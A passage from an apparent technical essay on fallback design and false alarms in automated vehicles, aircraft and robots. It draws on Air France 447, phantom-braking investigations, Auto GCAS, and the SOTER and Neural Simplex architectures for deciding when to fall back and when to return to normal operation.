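After the disconnection, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying corrected this with large sideways movements of the stick and pulled it back. Ten seconds later the nose was 11 degrees up, and the rate of climb eventually reached 7,000 feet per minute, which is possible at this altitude only by losing speed.

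The BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back. One possible explanation it gave is that the pilot at first pulled up to regain altitude that the instruments wrongly showed as lost. The computers correct the altitude reading for the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. When the measured Mach number dropped sharply, the displayed altitude fell by about 330 feet, although the aircraft had hardly descended.

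The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. When the continuous stall warning began, he applied full thrust and pulled back again. Over the next minute, the computers moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and it stayed there.

The left display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right display for at most 61. The right display took longest partly because the other copilot switched it to a different source just as its original source was recovering. A drop of less than a second in one of the three speeds, just after another had started to fall, was enough to trigger alternate law. Alternate law then lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds, until impact, although the ice that had caused it was gone for most of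 that time.

### A warning that stopped when the nose went up

The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number. The threshold is much higher at low Mach numbers than in fast cruise, where it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack.

This made the stall warning depend on the frozen probes. In the first seconds after the disconnection, it sounded twice, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, and the copilot who was not flying asked, "What is that?" Given the recorded angles of attack, the warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and sounded again shortly afterward. The BEA concluded that all three Mach readings had probably dropped, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and stopped the warning.

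The second failure came later, when the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the computers ignore all three when every measured speed is below 60 knots. Without a valid angle, there is no stall warning. This rule makes sense for preventing false alarms. But once flight 447 was falling steeply with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds.

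The aircraft was now so deeply stalled that its measured speeds had fallen below the limit for the stall warning, and the warning had stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot flying did so, the measured speeds rose above the limit and the warning came back. At least twice the pilot responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. It returned ten times before the impact.

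The stall warning was silent both when the wing was flying normally and when the sensor readings were invalid. A safer design would report the second case as unknown, as Zheng and colleagues recommend for learned components, or keep the warning on until valid readings showed that the stall had ended. The BEA suggested that a permanently active stall warning might help in some conditions.

The loss of the stall warning probably didn't change the outcome. The crew had not responded correctly during the 54 seconds while it sounded, and the BEA considered it doubtless too late to recover once the captain was back. But the silence made it considerably harder for the captain to understand the situation.

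### Did the fallback work?

There is a good case that the fallback to alternate law worked on Air France 447 and that the crew stalled a controllable aircraft. The control surfaces followed the pilots' commands throughout the flight. Alternate law was still designed to keep the aircraft nearly level when the stick was centered. In a BEA simulation of the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and there was a written procedure for flying without them.

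The first argument against the design concerns how the aircraft handled. The crew had to fly with one kind of response in pitch and another in roll, at an altitude where they had never practiced flying by hand. Alternate law also removed a cue that pilots of conventional aircraft rely on, which is having to pull harder to keep the nose up as the aircraft slows. An A330 in alternate law needs no extra pull, so if thrust is too low it can slow to a stall with the stick untouched.

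The crew of flight 447 had just chosen a slightly lower speed, so the engines were at 84 percent of their rated fan speed when the autothrust disconnected and locked them there. Level flight needed about 95 percent. The simulation therefore shows only that the aircraft would have stayed steady for a while without the crew.

The information was worse than the handling. The BEA's human-factors group set out what a crew needs if it is to respond well to a sudden fault, and flight 447's crew lacked nearly all of it:

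- **A sign that points to the problem.** The alarm for the autopilot was obvious, but no message said that the measured airspeeds disagreed, even though the computers had detected it. The screen listed consequences, along with a maximum speed and no minimum.
- **A response practiced until it is automatic.** Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed some months earlier. It took place at low altitude, they expected it, and it produced none of the messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident.
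- **No signals that suggest the wrong action.** The flight director's crossbars vanished and reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, they came back set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The procedure calls for pilots to switch the flight director off, but nobody did.
- **Enough attention left over.** A separate alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

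### How other crews fared

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and 12 of the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. One aircraft had invalid speeds for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. All 13 stayed within their flight limits, and apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

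So most crews could fly the aircraft, but the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not recognized the problem. Stall warnings sounded in nine cases, and crews often thought they didn't fit the situation. In two cases, a crew re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to an accident in November 2003. After at least two probes iced over, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose reached 13 degrees up, and the stall warning sounded several times. The events began much like those of flight 447, but this crew obeyed the warning and pushed the nose down hard each time. Although the maneuvers were violent, the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

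These flights weaken the argument that the crew of flight 447 was simply incompetent, though they don't explain why the pilot kept the nose up for so long. They also suggest that the fallback failed because it relied on the crew, since only the control law had a record of doing what its designers assumed. Regulators had classified the loss of airspeed as no worse than "major" because they expected pilots to diagnose it quickly and follow the procedure. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had studied the earlier incidents, but they concentrated on better probes and missed that crews weren't using the procedure. Air France fitted the first of the new probes to one of its aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

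The BEA lists as causes the iced probes, the inputs that destabilized the aircraft, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, the late and insufficient correction of the climb, and the failure to recognize the stall. The reasons it gives include training, poor feedback from earlier incidents, the lack of an airspeed message, and the flight director. It also observes that a crew that loses control at the start can't diagnose the fault, so both safeguards expected of the crew fail together.

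The BEA's 41 recommendations included regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude, training in every control law, and exercises that surprise the crew. The BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and to study high-altitude clouds and then revise the probe tests. It favored making pilots re-engage the flight director themselves after it drops out.

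### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one

On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich had the opposite problem, because a protection stayed on when it should have been off. Eight minutes after takeoff, one of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later a second stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The two agreed closely, so the computers discarded the third sensor, the only one still working, as Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue* explains.

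The angle-of-attack limit changes with the phase of flight, so readings that were harmless early in the climb later exceeded it. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, according to a summary of the interim report by Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015). Afterward, a pilot still had to keep pulling on the stick to hold the aircraft level.

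The crew asked the airline's maintenance staff for help by text message. They first switched off the third air-data unit, which had no effect, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*. After studying the data, the staff suggested switching off the second unit, and warned that turning off the first two would trigger alternate law. The crew did this at 08:59, almost an hour after the captain had first noticed something wrong. The BFU reports that the aircraft changed to alternate law, the constant pull was no longer necessary, and the autopilot worked again. The crew continued to Munich and landed safely.

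Regulators first told crews of the A320 family, which includes the A321, how to respond to this false protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration later replaced that order with one to inspect the sensors and replace certain types, according to the Department of Transportation.

### AirAsia 8501: a fallback set off by a reset

Less than two months later, AirAsia flight 8501 crashed on its way from Indonesia to Singapore, killing 162 people. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) reported that the trouble began with a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement. The A320's maintenance records listed 23 rudder-system malfunctions in the year before the crash, and they became more frequent toward the end, according to Aviation Today's *AirAsia Flight 8501 Crash Caused by Pilot Error, Rudder Units* (2015).

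The fault set off four cautions during the flight. After the fourth, the crew should have reset two computers in turn with the overhead switches. According to a summary republished by Radschool, they instead pulled and reset the circuit breakers, which the captain had seen an engineer do on the ground three days earlier. Neither computer returned to normal. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law.

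Nine seconds passed before anyone took manual control, according to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*. The aircraft then climbed rapidly and stalled. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) quotes Indonesian investigators as concluding that the crew could not have recovered from the stall.

On this flight, the stall warning kept sounding until the recording ended, so a better warning on flight 447 might not have been enough by itself. The airspeed probes on this flight had not iced over, but in both accidents a crew busy with something else suddenly had to fly by hand in a mode that permits a stall.

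The Lufthansa crew flew in the same mode without difficulty. They had chosen to enter it, knew why, and had an hour of flying left to get used to it. Three flights with different faults can't prove that these advantages were the reason, but they suggest that how a fallback begins matters as much as what it does. A designer could often give the crew a few seconds of steady flight and a clear statement of what has failed before asking them to act.

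Airbus aircraft still switch to alternate law unexpectedly. On July 6, 2026, a British Airways A320 did so after losing air data on its way to London, according to MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320’s Stall Protection*. The crew received two stall warnings, declared an emergency and landed safely. British investigators are examining the incident.

### Flying without the airspeed

The oldest remedy for a lost airspeed reading is to fly by pitch and engine power instead. At a known weight and altitude, a given combination of the two produces a predictable speed. Gyroscopes measure the pitch, and the engines have their own sensors, so ice in a Pitot probe affects neither measurement. In cruise, Airbus has crews turn off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, set the nose about 5 degrees up and apply climb power. They can then look up more exact settings for level flight. The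 procedure is meant for when the loss of the reading endangers the flight, and several crews the BEA studied saw no need for it.

A computer can also estimate the speed from other measurements. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight, which the BEA writes as

mg = K × Pₛ × C × M²

where mg is the weight, K a constant for the aircraft, Pₛ the surrounding air pressure, C the lift coefficient and M the Mach number. The angle of attack determines C, so the computer can solve for M. Suppose C is 50 percent higher than it was at Mach 0.80, with the same weight and pressure. The Mach number is then 0.80 ÷ √1.5, or about 0.65.

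The speed estimate is less precise in cruise, where flight 447 needed it, than on approach. A 1-degree change in the angle of attack corresponds to about 5 knots on approach but about 25 in cruise, so a 1-degree sensor error would shift the estimated cruising speed by about 25 knots. If the angle-of-attack sensors stuck, as Lufthansa's did, the estimate would be useless.

Satellite navigation gives another way to estimate airspeed, by correcting ground speed for wind. But the aircraft calculates the wind from its measured airspeed. In an example from the BEA, an A330 flies at 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. Ice then reduces the measured airspeed to 182 knots, and the computer infers a tailwind of 249 knots. Subtracting that wind from the ground speed gives 182 knots again, which appears to confirm the wrong reading. The calculation is useful only with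 a wind estimate from before the fault or from another source.

Airbus offers the Back-Up Speed Scale for the A320 and A330 families. It replaces the normal speed display with colored bands, based on the angle of attack, that show whether the aircraft is too slow or too fast. Pilots may use it only below 25,000 feet, so at 35,000 feet the crew of flight 447 would still have needed to fly by pitch and thrust settings. The Airbus A350 and Boeing 787 can display a calculated backup speed in knots.

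## False alarms and the cost of unnecessary fallbacks

The fault-protection software on the NEAR asteroid mission aborted an orbit-insertion burn although the engine was starting normally. Engineers call an alarm that triggers, or would trigger, an unnecessary fallback a *nuisance alarm*. Designers can make such alarms rarer by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults or take longer to detect them. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the world model is wrong.

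### When an alarm justifies a fallback

Let p be the probability that the world model is wrong, taking the alarm into account. The decision also depends on three costs, all in the same unit:

- **C** is the cost of falling back when the model is right, such as a delay or a small risk of being hit from behind.
- **L** is the loss from continuing when the model is wrong.
- **F** is the loss from falling back when the model is wrong, since a fallback rarely prevents all harm.

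Continuing costs pL on average, and falling back costs (1 − p)C + pF. Falling back is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + L − F)

If C is 2, L is 100 and F is 20, the threshold is 2 ÷ 82, or 2.4 percent. At that level the system should fall back even though about 40 of every 41 fallbacks will be unnecessary. If the fallback barely helps and F is 95, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 7, or 29 percent. So a better fallback justifies a more sensitive alarm. If F is as large as L, no alarm can justify the fallback.

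The values in the formula change as the system moves. A car far from an obstacle can wait for another measurement at little risk, but as the gap shrinks, braking prevents less of the harm and F rises toward L. Designers should therefore apply the formula while the fallback still works well. C can also grow when many machines fall back together, as happened when robotaxis stalled in San Francisco.

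### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it detects nearly every fault. Suppose the model fails once every 10,000 hours on average, and the monitor detects 99 percent of failures but raises a false alarm every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 percent of its alarms will be real.

With the first set of costs, 1 percent is below the threshold of 2.4 percent, so the system should not fall back on this alarm alone. Falling back on every alarm would cost 200 for the false alarms and about 21 for the real failure, while ignoring the monitor would cost only 100. Falling back on every alarm becomes worthwhile when the monitor raises fewer than about 40 false alarms in 10,000 hours.

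At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, 9 percent of the alarms would be real and the total cost would drop from 221 to about 41. If the change also lowered the detection rate to 90 percent of failures, the cost would be 48. When failures are rare, a designer usually gains more by removing false alarms than by catching the last few failures.

The model's failure rate is often the least certain of these numbers, especially in a new environment. If the model failed once every 1,000 hours, 9 percent of the original monitor's alarms would be real, and the system should act on its alarms after all.

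### Phantom braking in Teslas and Hondas

Drivers call it *phantom braking* when a car slows sharply with nothing in its way. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has investigated it in three groups of cars. Drivers or manufacturers reported the crashes and injuries in the table as possibly related.

| Cars | Number of cars | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
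| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed on June 29, 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Under engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Under engineering analysis since January 2025 |

The Tesla inquiry began in February 2022 with 354 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). It concerned adaptive cruise control and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions, which are separate from emergency braking. NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes cars typically losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car stopped completely or left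 its lane.

Some of the reports coincide with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and the number of incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

The Honda inquiry concerned emergency braking and began the same month. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. Two years later NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported the totals in the table, and TFLcar's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Honda Phantom Braking Issue Affecting 3 Million Cars* gives the exact number of vehicles as 2,997,604.

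Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. But many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Honda again suggested customer misunderstanding in the second case, which NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes. A car-complaint site's page, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, lists that case as pending, with no recall yet. Both Honda cases still appear to be open.

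In April 2026, a jury cleared Honda in a class action over the same problem. Honda had argued that no such system can be perfect and that an imperfect one is not necessarily defective, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Three months later, it offered new software for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. Honda's first notice to dealers, *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026), attributed possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues." A week later, Honda (2026) replaced this with a statement that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how strongly, the car slows down.

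These figures can't be converted into false-alarm rates because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how far the cars had driven. NHTSA also noticed that Tesla complaints rose with publicity. The figures do suggest that C varies widely. If a Tesla lost 15 miles per hour in two seconds, an inattentive driver behind it would end up about 7 meters closer. Emergency braking can slow a car much more sharply, which may be why only the Honda reports include crashes.

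### False-activation tests for emergency braking

Needless emergency stops have to be weighed against the crashes that emergency braking prevents. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate that its new emergency braking standard, FMVSS No. 127, would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The standard will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. They must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians.

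The standard includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 kilometers per hour (50 miles per hour). In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadwork trenches, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies. The Tesla slowdown of 15 miles per hour in two seconds averages about 0.34 g, so it would exceed this limit, although the standard doesn't cover cruise control.

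These tests can expose known weaknesses, such as strong radar reflections from metal, but they can't measure how often a car brakes unnecessarily on ordinary roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of varied driving without a case of it.

In May 2024, NHTSA (2024) issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that gave manufacturers until September 1, 2029, to comply, and small-volume manufacturers another year. Its November amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), kept those dates. They still apply, but on November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving each back two years, to 2031 and 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models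 had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court over the standard in January 2025, and the case is on hold. Harris and colleagues report that the group's president had predicted the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers." Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay."

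The dispute is about performance, because manufacturers already fit emergency braking to nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system that must react at 90 miles per hour has to recognize obstacles from farther away, where its sensors provide less information. Unless detection also improves, the system will produce more false alarms.

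### How Auto GCAS avoids nuisance alarms

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is probably the best-documented example of a system designed to avoid nuisance alarms. Fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly close to mountains on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted these maneuvers.

Its developers, who included the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, therefore ranked its three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions with the ground. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can do so only if pilots leave it on, which they will do only if it almost never interferes with their flying.

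The system meets the second requirement by waiting until almost the last moment. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 meters per second. A 5 g pull-up leaves about 4 g to bend its path upward, so it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,600 meters and loses about 210 meters of height before it levels off. The aircraft is descending at 125 meters per second, so starting the recovery five seconds early would keep it 625 meters higher and rule out many maneuvers that pilots fly safely.

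Test pilots flew the system directly at terrain to see whether it would recover, and flew ordinary low-level maneuvers to see whether it would interfere. Their judgments suggested that a recovery is a nuisance if it starts more than about a second and a half before the last possible moment. By then a competent pilot who intended to pull up would usually have done so, so the lack of a response is good evidence that something is wrong. The pilot can still override the system.

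Ground collisions had accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in 2014, and by 2019 it had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. Later counts were ten or more aircraft. These totals are evidence that the system works, but they don't show how often it makes needless recoveries.

Waiting until the last moment works only if the system can calculate when that is. Auto GCAS does this with a terrain map, the aircraft's position and a model of how quickly it can pull up. After an invalidation alarm, a similar calculation may be wrong, as it was for the car on the slippery road. The system then has to act earlier than Auto GCAS does, which causes more unnecessary fallbacks.

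### Combining several monitors

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one monitor to detect a fault before the system falls back. Suppose each monitor misses 1 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks when nothing is wrong. The combined error rates depend on how many monitors have to agree and whether their errors are independent. The last two columns assume that a tenth of each monitor's errors have a cause that affects all the monitors at once.

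| Rule for falling back | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, some shared causes | False alarms, some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With two monitors, the same threshold as before determines whether to fall back when either one sounds or wait for both. At the first set of costs, falling back on either alarm is better if a fault is present in more than 2.4 percent of the checks, and waiting for both is better if faults are rarer. Requiring two of three monitors to agree gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults than a single monitor, but it needs more hardware.

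Using several monitors helps much less when their errors share a cause. If even a tenth of the errors are shared, the either-of-two rule misses about 11 times as many faults as it would with independent errors, and the two-of-three rule misses about four times as many. If all the errors were shared, three monitors would do no better than one. On Air France 447, ice affected all three airspeed probes within seconds. On Lufthansa 1829, the system rejected the correct sensor because the two stuck ones agreed.

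A system with only one monitor can wait to see whether an alarm persists. This removes brief false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, sometimes when the system needs to act quickly. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the car's software held back emergency action for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.

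According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, which left 0.2 seconds after the one-second wait. Braking at 7 meters per second squared during the wait would have cut the car's speed of roughly 40 miles per hour by about 16. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving. After the crash, Uber removed the wait.

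### When people stop responding

False alarms do further damage when the fallback depends on a person. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real, depending on the group. About 90 percent of the students responded to a share of the alarms close to the share that were real. Someone who cannot tell which alarms are real and answers a quarter of them will miss about three quarters of the real ones.

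Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared false alarms with misses in 2007. They had 32 students follow a moving target while an imperfect automatic aid watched a set of gauges. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. Misses appeared only to make the students less willing to trust the aid when it was silent, while false alarms did that and also made them less willing to act on an alarm.

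Professionals who can check alerts for themselves may cope better with false ones. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision alerts at five US air traffic control centers, almost half of them false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers can check an alert against their radar screens, and they had often dealt with a conflict before the alert came. Bliss's students couldn't make such a check, and neither can a driver whose car reports only that its model is wrong.

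People may also turn an alarm off. When researchers from IIHS, a US road-safety institute, inspected Hondas that owners had brought in for service, about a third had lane-departure warning switched on, while nearly all had forward-collision warning on. Drivers often cross lane markings deliberately, so they get far more unnecessary lane-departure warnings than collision warnings. The Miami Herald reported that some Honda owners in the phantom-braking lawsuit said they had stopped driving their cars, although they could have switched the braking system off with a button.

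An organization can also block an alarm for everyone. At Guam's airport, the US Federal Aviation Administration had blocked low-altitude warnings within 54 nautical miles to reduce nuisance alarms, but no one had fixed the problem that caused them. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill a few miles from the runway, killing 228 people. In a later simulation, the unmodified system warned controllers about a minute before the impact. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's errors but listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor.

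### Cheap and reversible steps first

A system can use a *graded response* instead of choosing between carrying on and a full fallback. It starts with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, and goes further only if the evidence gets stronger. The collision-avoidance system on airliners works this way. It first alerts the pilots to a nearby aircraft, and only later instructs them to climb or descend.

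Each step has its own threshold. In the earlier example, full braking has a C of 2 and an F of 20. Suppose the car can instead ease off the accelerator, with a loss of 0.2 if the alarm is false and 70 if it is real. Easing off is better than carrying on when p exceeds 0.2 ÷ 30.2, or 0.7 percent. Going on to full braking adds 1.8 to the loss if the alarm is false and prevents a further loss of 50 if it is real, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1.8 ÷ 51.8, or 3.5 percent. Alarms from the monitor that was right 1 percent of the time could therefore justify easing off, but not full braking.

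A small step can also provide evidence for choosing the next one. Gentle braking shows whether a car's brakes respond as expected, though it reveals little about how much grip remains. If nothing unusual happens, the car can speed up again, and its passengers may hardly notice.

When the fault is real, every mild step uses up time. Suppose the car on the slippery road, traveling at 15 meters per second, brakes at 1 meter per second squared for one second before it brakes fully. It needs a total of 47.8 meters to stop, instead of the 38.2 meters it would need with immediate full braking. If the obstacle is 38.2 meters away, the car hits it at 7.5 meters per second (27 kilometers per hour).

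Designers should therefore count the mild steps as part of the delay in the timing condition, and have the car keep enough distance in normal operation to allow for them. If the distance is already too short when the alarm sounds, the car should skip the mild steps and use whatever fallback the threshold supports. Designers must also check that no early step blocks a later one. For example, the delivery drone would block a later step by hovering too long over the lake.

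## Deciding when to return to normal operation

Some faults are temporary, as when a car leaves a patch of ice or a drone moves away from a wall that its fast controller was about to hit. The system should then return to normal operation. But a fallback often avoids the conditions that exposed the fault, so a lack of alarms from the monitor may provide no new evidence that the fault has passed. This weakens the obvious rule of returning once the monitor has raised no alarms for a while.

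### Why silence proves little

If the car drives slowly and brakes only gently after its alarm, the monitor will stay quiet whether or not the road is slippery.

Suppose that after the alarm there is a 50 percent chance that the model is wrong. A wrong model would set off another alarm in 90 percent of hours of normal driving, but in only 2 percent of hours of cautious driving, which is the fallback. If we ignore false alarms, one hour without an alarm would lower the chance that the model is wrong to 9 percent in normal driving, but only to 49.5 percent in the fallback.

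With the first set of costs used earlier for false alarms, falling back is worthwhile as long as this probability is above 2.4 percent. The probability would drop below that after two quiet hours of normal driving or 183 quiet hours in the fallback.

The car needs evidence that normal driving is safe before it resumes driving normally without supervision. To get that evidence, it could brake hard on an empty road, or drive normally with a person ready to take over. The advanced controller can also run in *shadow mode*, where it computes commands that the system does not carry out. This shows what the controller would have done, but not how the car would have moved on the road.

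The quiet period may also be too short. The monitor on the robot in the wind takes at least 32 steps to raise an alarm, so 30 steps without an alarm after a restart are no evidence about that wind.

### A margin before switching back

A system that returns at the edge of the recoverable region may have to switch again at once. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, therefore use a smaller region inside the safe one. The decision module runs every Δ seconds. It switches to the baseline controller if any possible command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, and switches back only when the robot is in the inner region. The design has to meet three conditions:

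- The baseline controller never lets the robot leave the safe region.
- From any safe state, the baseline controller eventually brings the robot into the inner region and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- No command can take the robot from the inner region to an unsafe state within 2Δ.

The second condition guarantees that control returns to the advanced controller, but the safety proof does not depend on this condition. The third ensures that the advanced controller then keeps control for at least one cycle.

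Suppose a robot can stop almost instantly, moves at up to 2 meters per second and checks its position every half second. It can travel 2 meters in two cycles, so the baseline controller takes over when a wall is less than 2 meters away. If the advanced controller resumed at 2 meters, it might be replaced again half a second later. Waiting until the wall is 4 meters away gives the advanced controller at least one second before the baseline controller has to take over again.

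Desai and colleagues apply the same idea to a drone's battery. The drone lands when its charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and it resumes its mission only when the charge is above 85 percent, which in practice means after someone has recharged it.

On one test course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the advanced controller, which could cause collisions, 24 seconds with only the baseline controller, and 14 seconds when it switched between them. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometers, the advanced controllers were in use more than 96 percent of the time. Desai and colleagues counted 109 cases in which a baseline controller took over and prevented a possible failure.

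The drone also crashed 34 times because the computer did not run the baseline controller soon enough after the decision module ordered the switch. If these crashes are not among the 109 cases, about one in four necessary takeovers failed. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent this. Until it does, automatic return adds risk, because each return can lead to another switch, which could fail.

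### A minimum time in fallback

A margin does not help if the trigger has nothing to do with the robot's position. For example, a loose sensor cable might fail for one second in every ten, even when the robot is far from any wall. SOTER sets no minimum time in fallback, but designers can add one. With a minimum of 60 seconds, the system can return at most 60 times an hour. Designers can also have the system double the wait after each failed return and stay in fallback after the third.

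The wait before returning to normal operation can't be longer than the robot can sustain the fallback. A drone hovering over a lake, for example, can't stay there for ten minutes. Repeated returns also add false alarms. If the robot's monitor restarts after each return with a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten restarts can reach 40 percent.

### Retraining the controller first

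A faulty controller may repeat its mistake when it regains control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the advanced controller, a neural network, during fallback. The network runs in shadow mode while the baseline controller is in charge. At each step, a simulation computes where the network's command would have led. The training algorithm heavily penalizes commands that lead to an unrecoverable state and rewards good performance otherwise.

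Two tests have been proposed for returning control from the baseline controller to the network. The first simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if the baseline controller would not have to take over during that time. The second requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. One simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 meters per second. When it is moving at that speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 meters. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away.

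The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the network without a baseline controller from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. These 71,000 updates helped more than adding 3 million steps to the initial training.

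They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The baseline controller simply turned off the pump. They deliberately gave the network too little initial training. Of the first 400 runs, 250 needed a takeover, but none of the next 9,600 did.

These results come from tests in which the controller was bad but the plant model was correct. The rover's obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gains might be smaller in other settings. A more basic problem after an invalidation alarm is that the retraining and both return tests use the plant model, which the alarm indicates is wrong.

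Suppose the floor is slippery and the rover can brake only half as hard as assumed. From full speed, it then needs 0.4 meters to stop instead of 0.2. If the baseline controller takes over 0.41 meters from the obstacle, the rover stops 1 centimeter away instead of 21. Retraining won't correct this, because the simulation still uses the original braking strength. Phan and colleagues leave such model errors to future work.

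### Automatic, approved or latched

Designers can let the system return to normal operation by itself, require a person's approval, or keep it in fallback until the task ends. A fallback that stays on after its trigger has cleared is *latched*.

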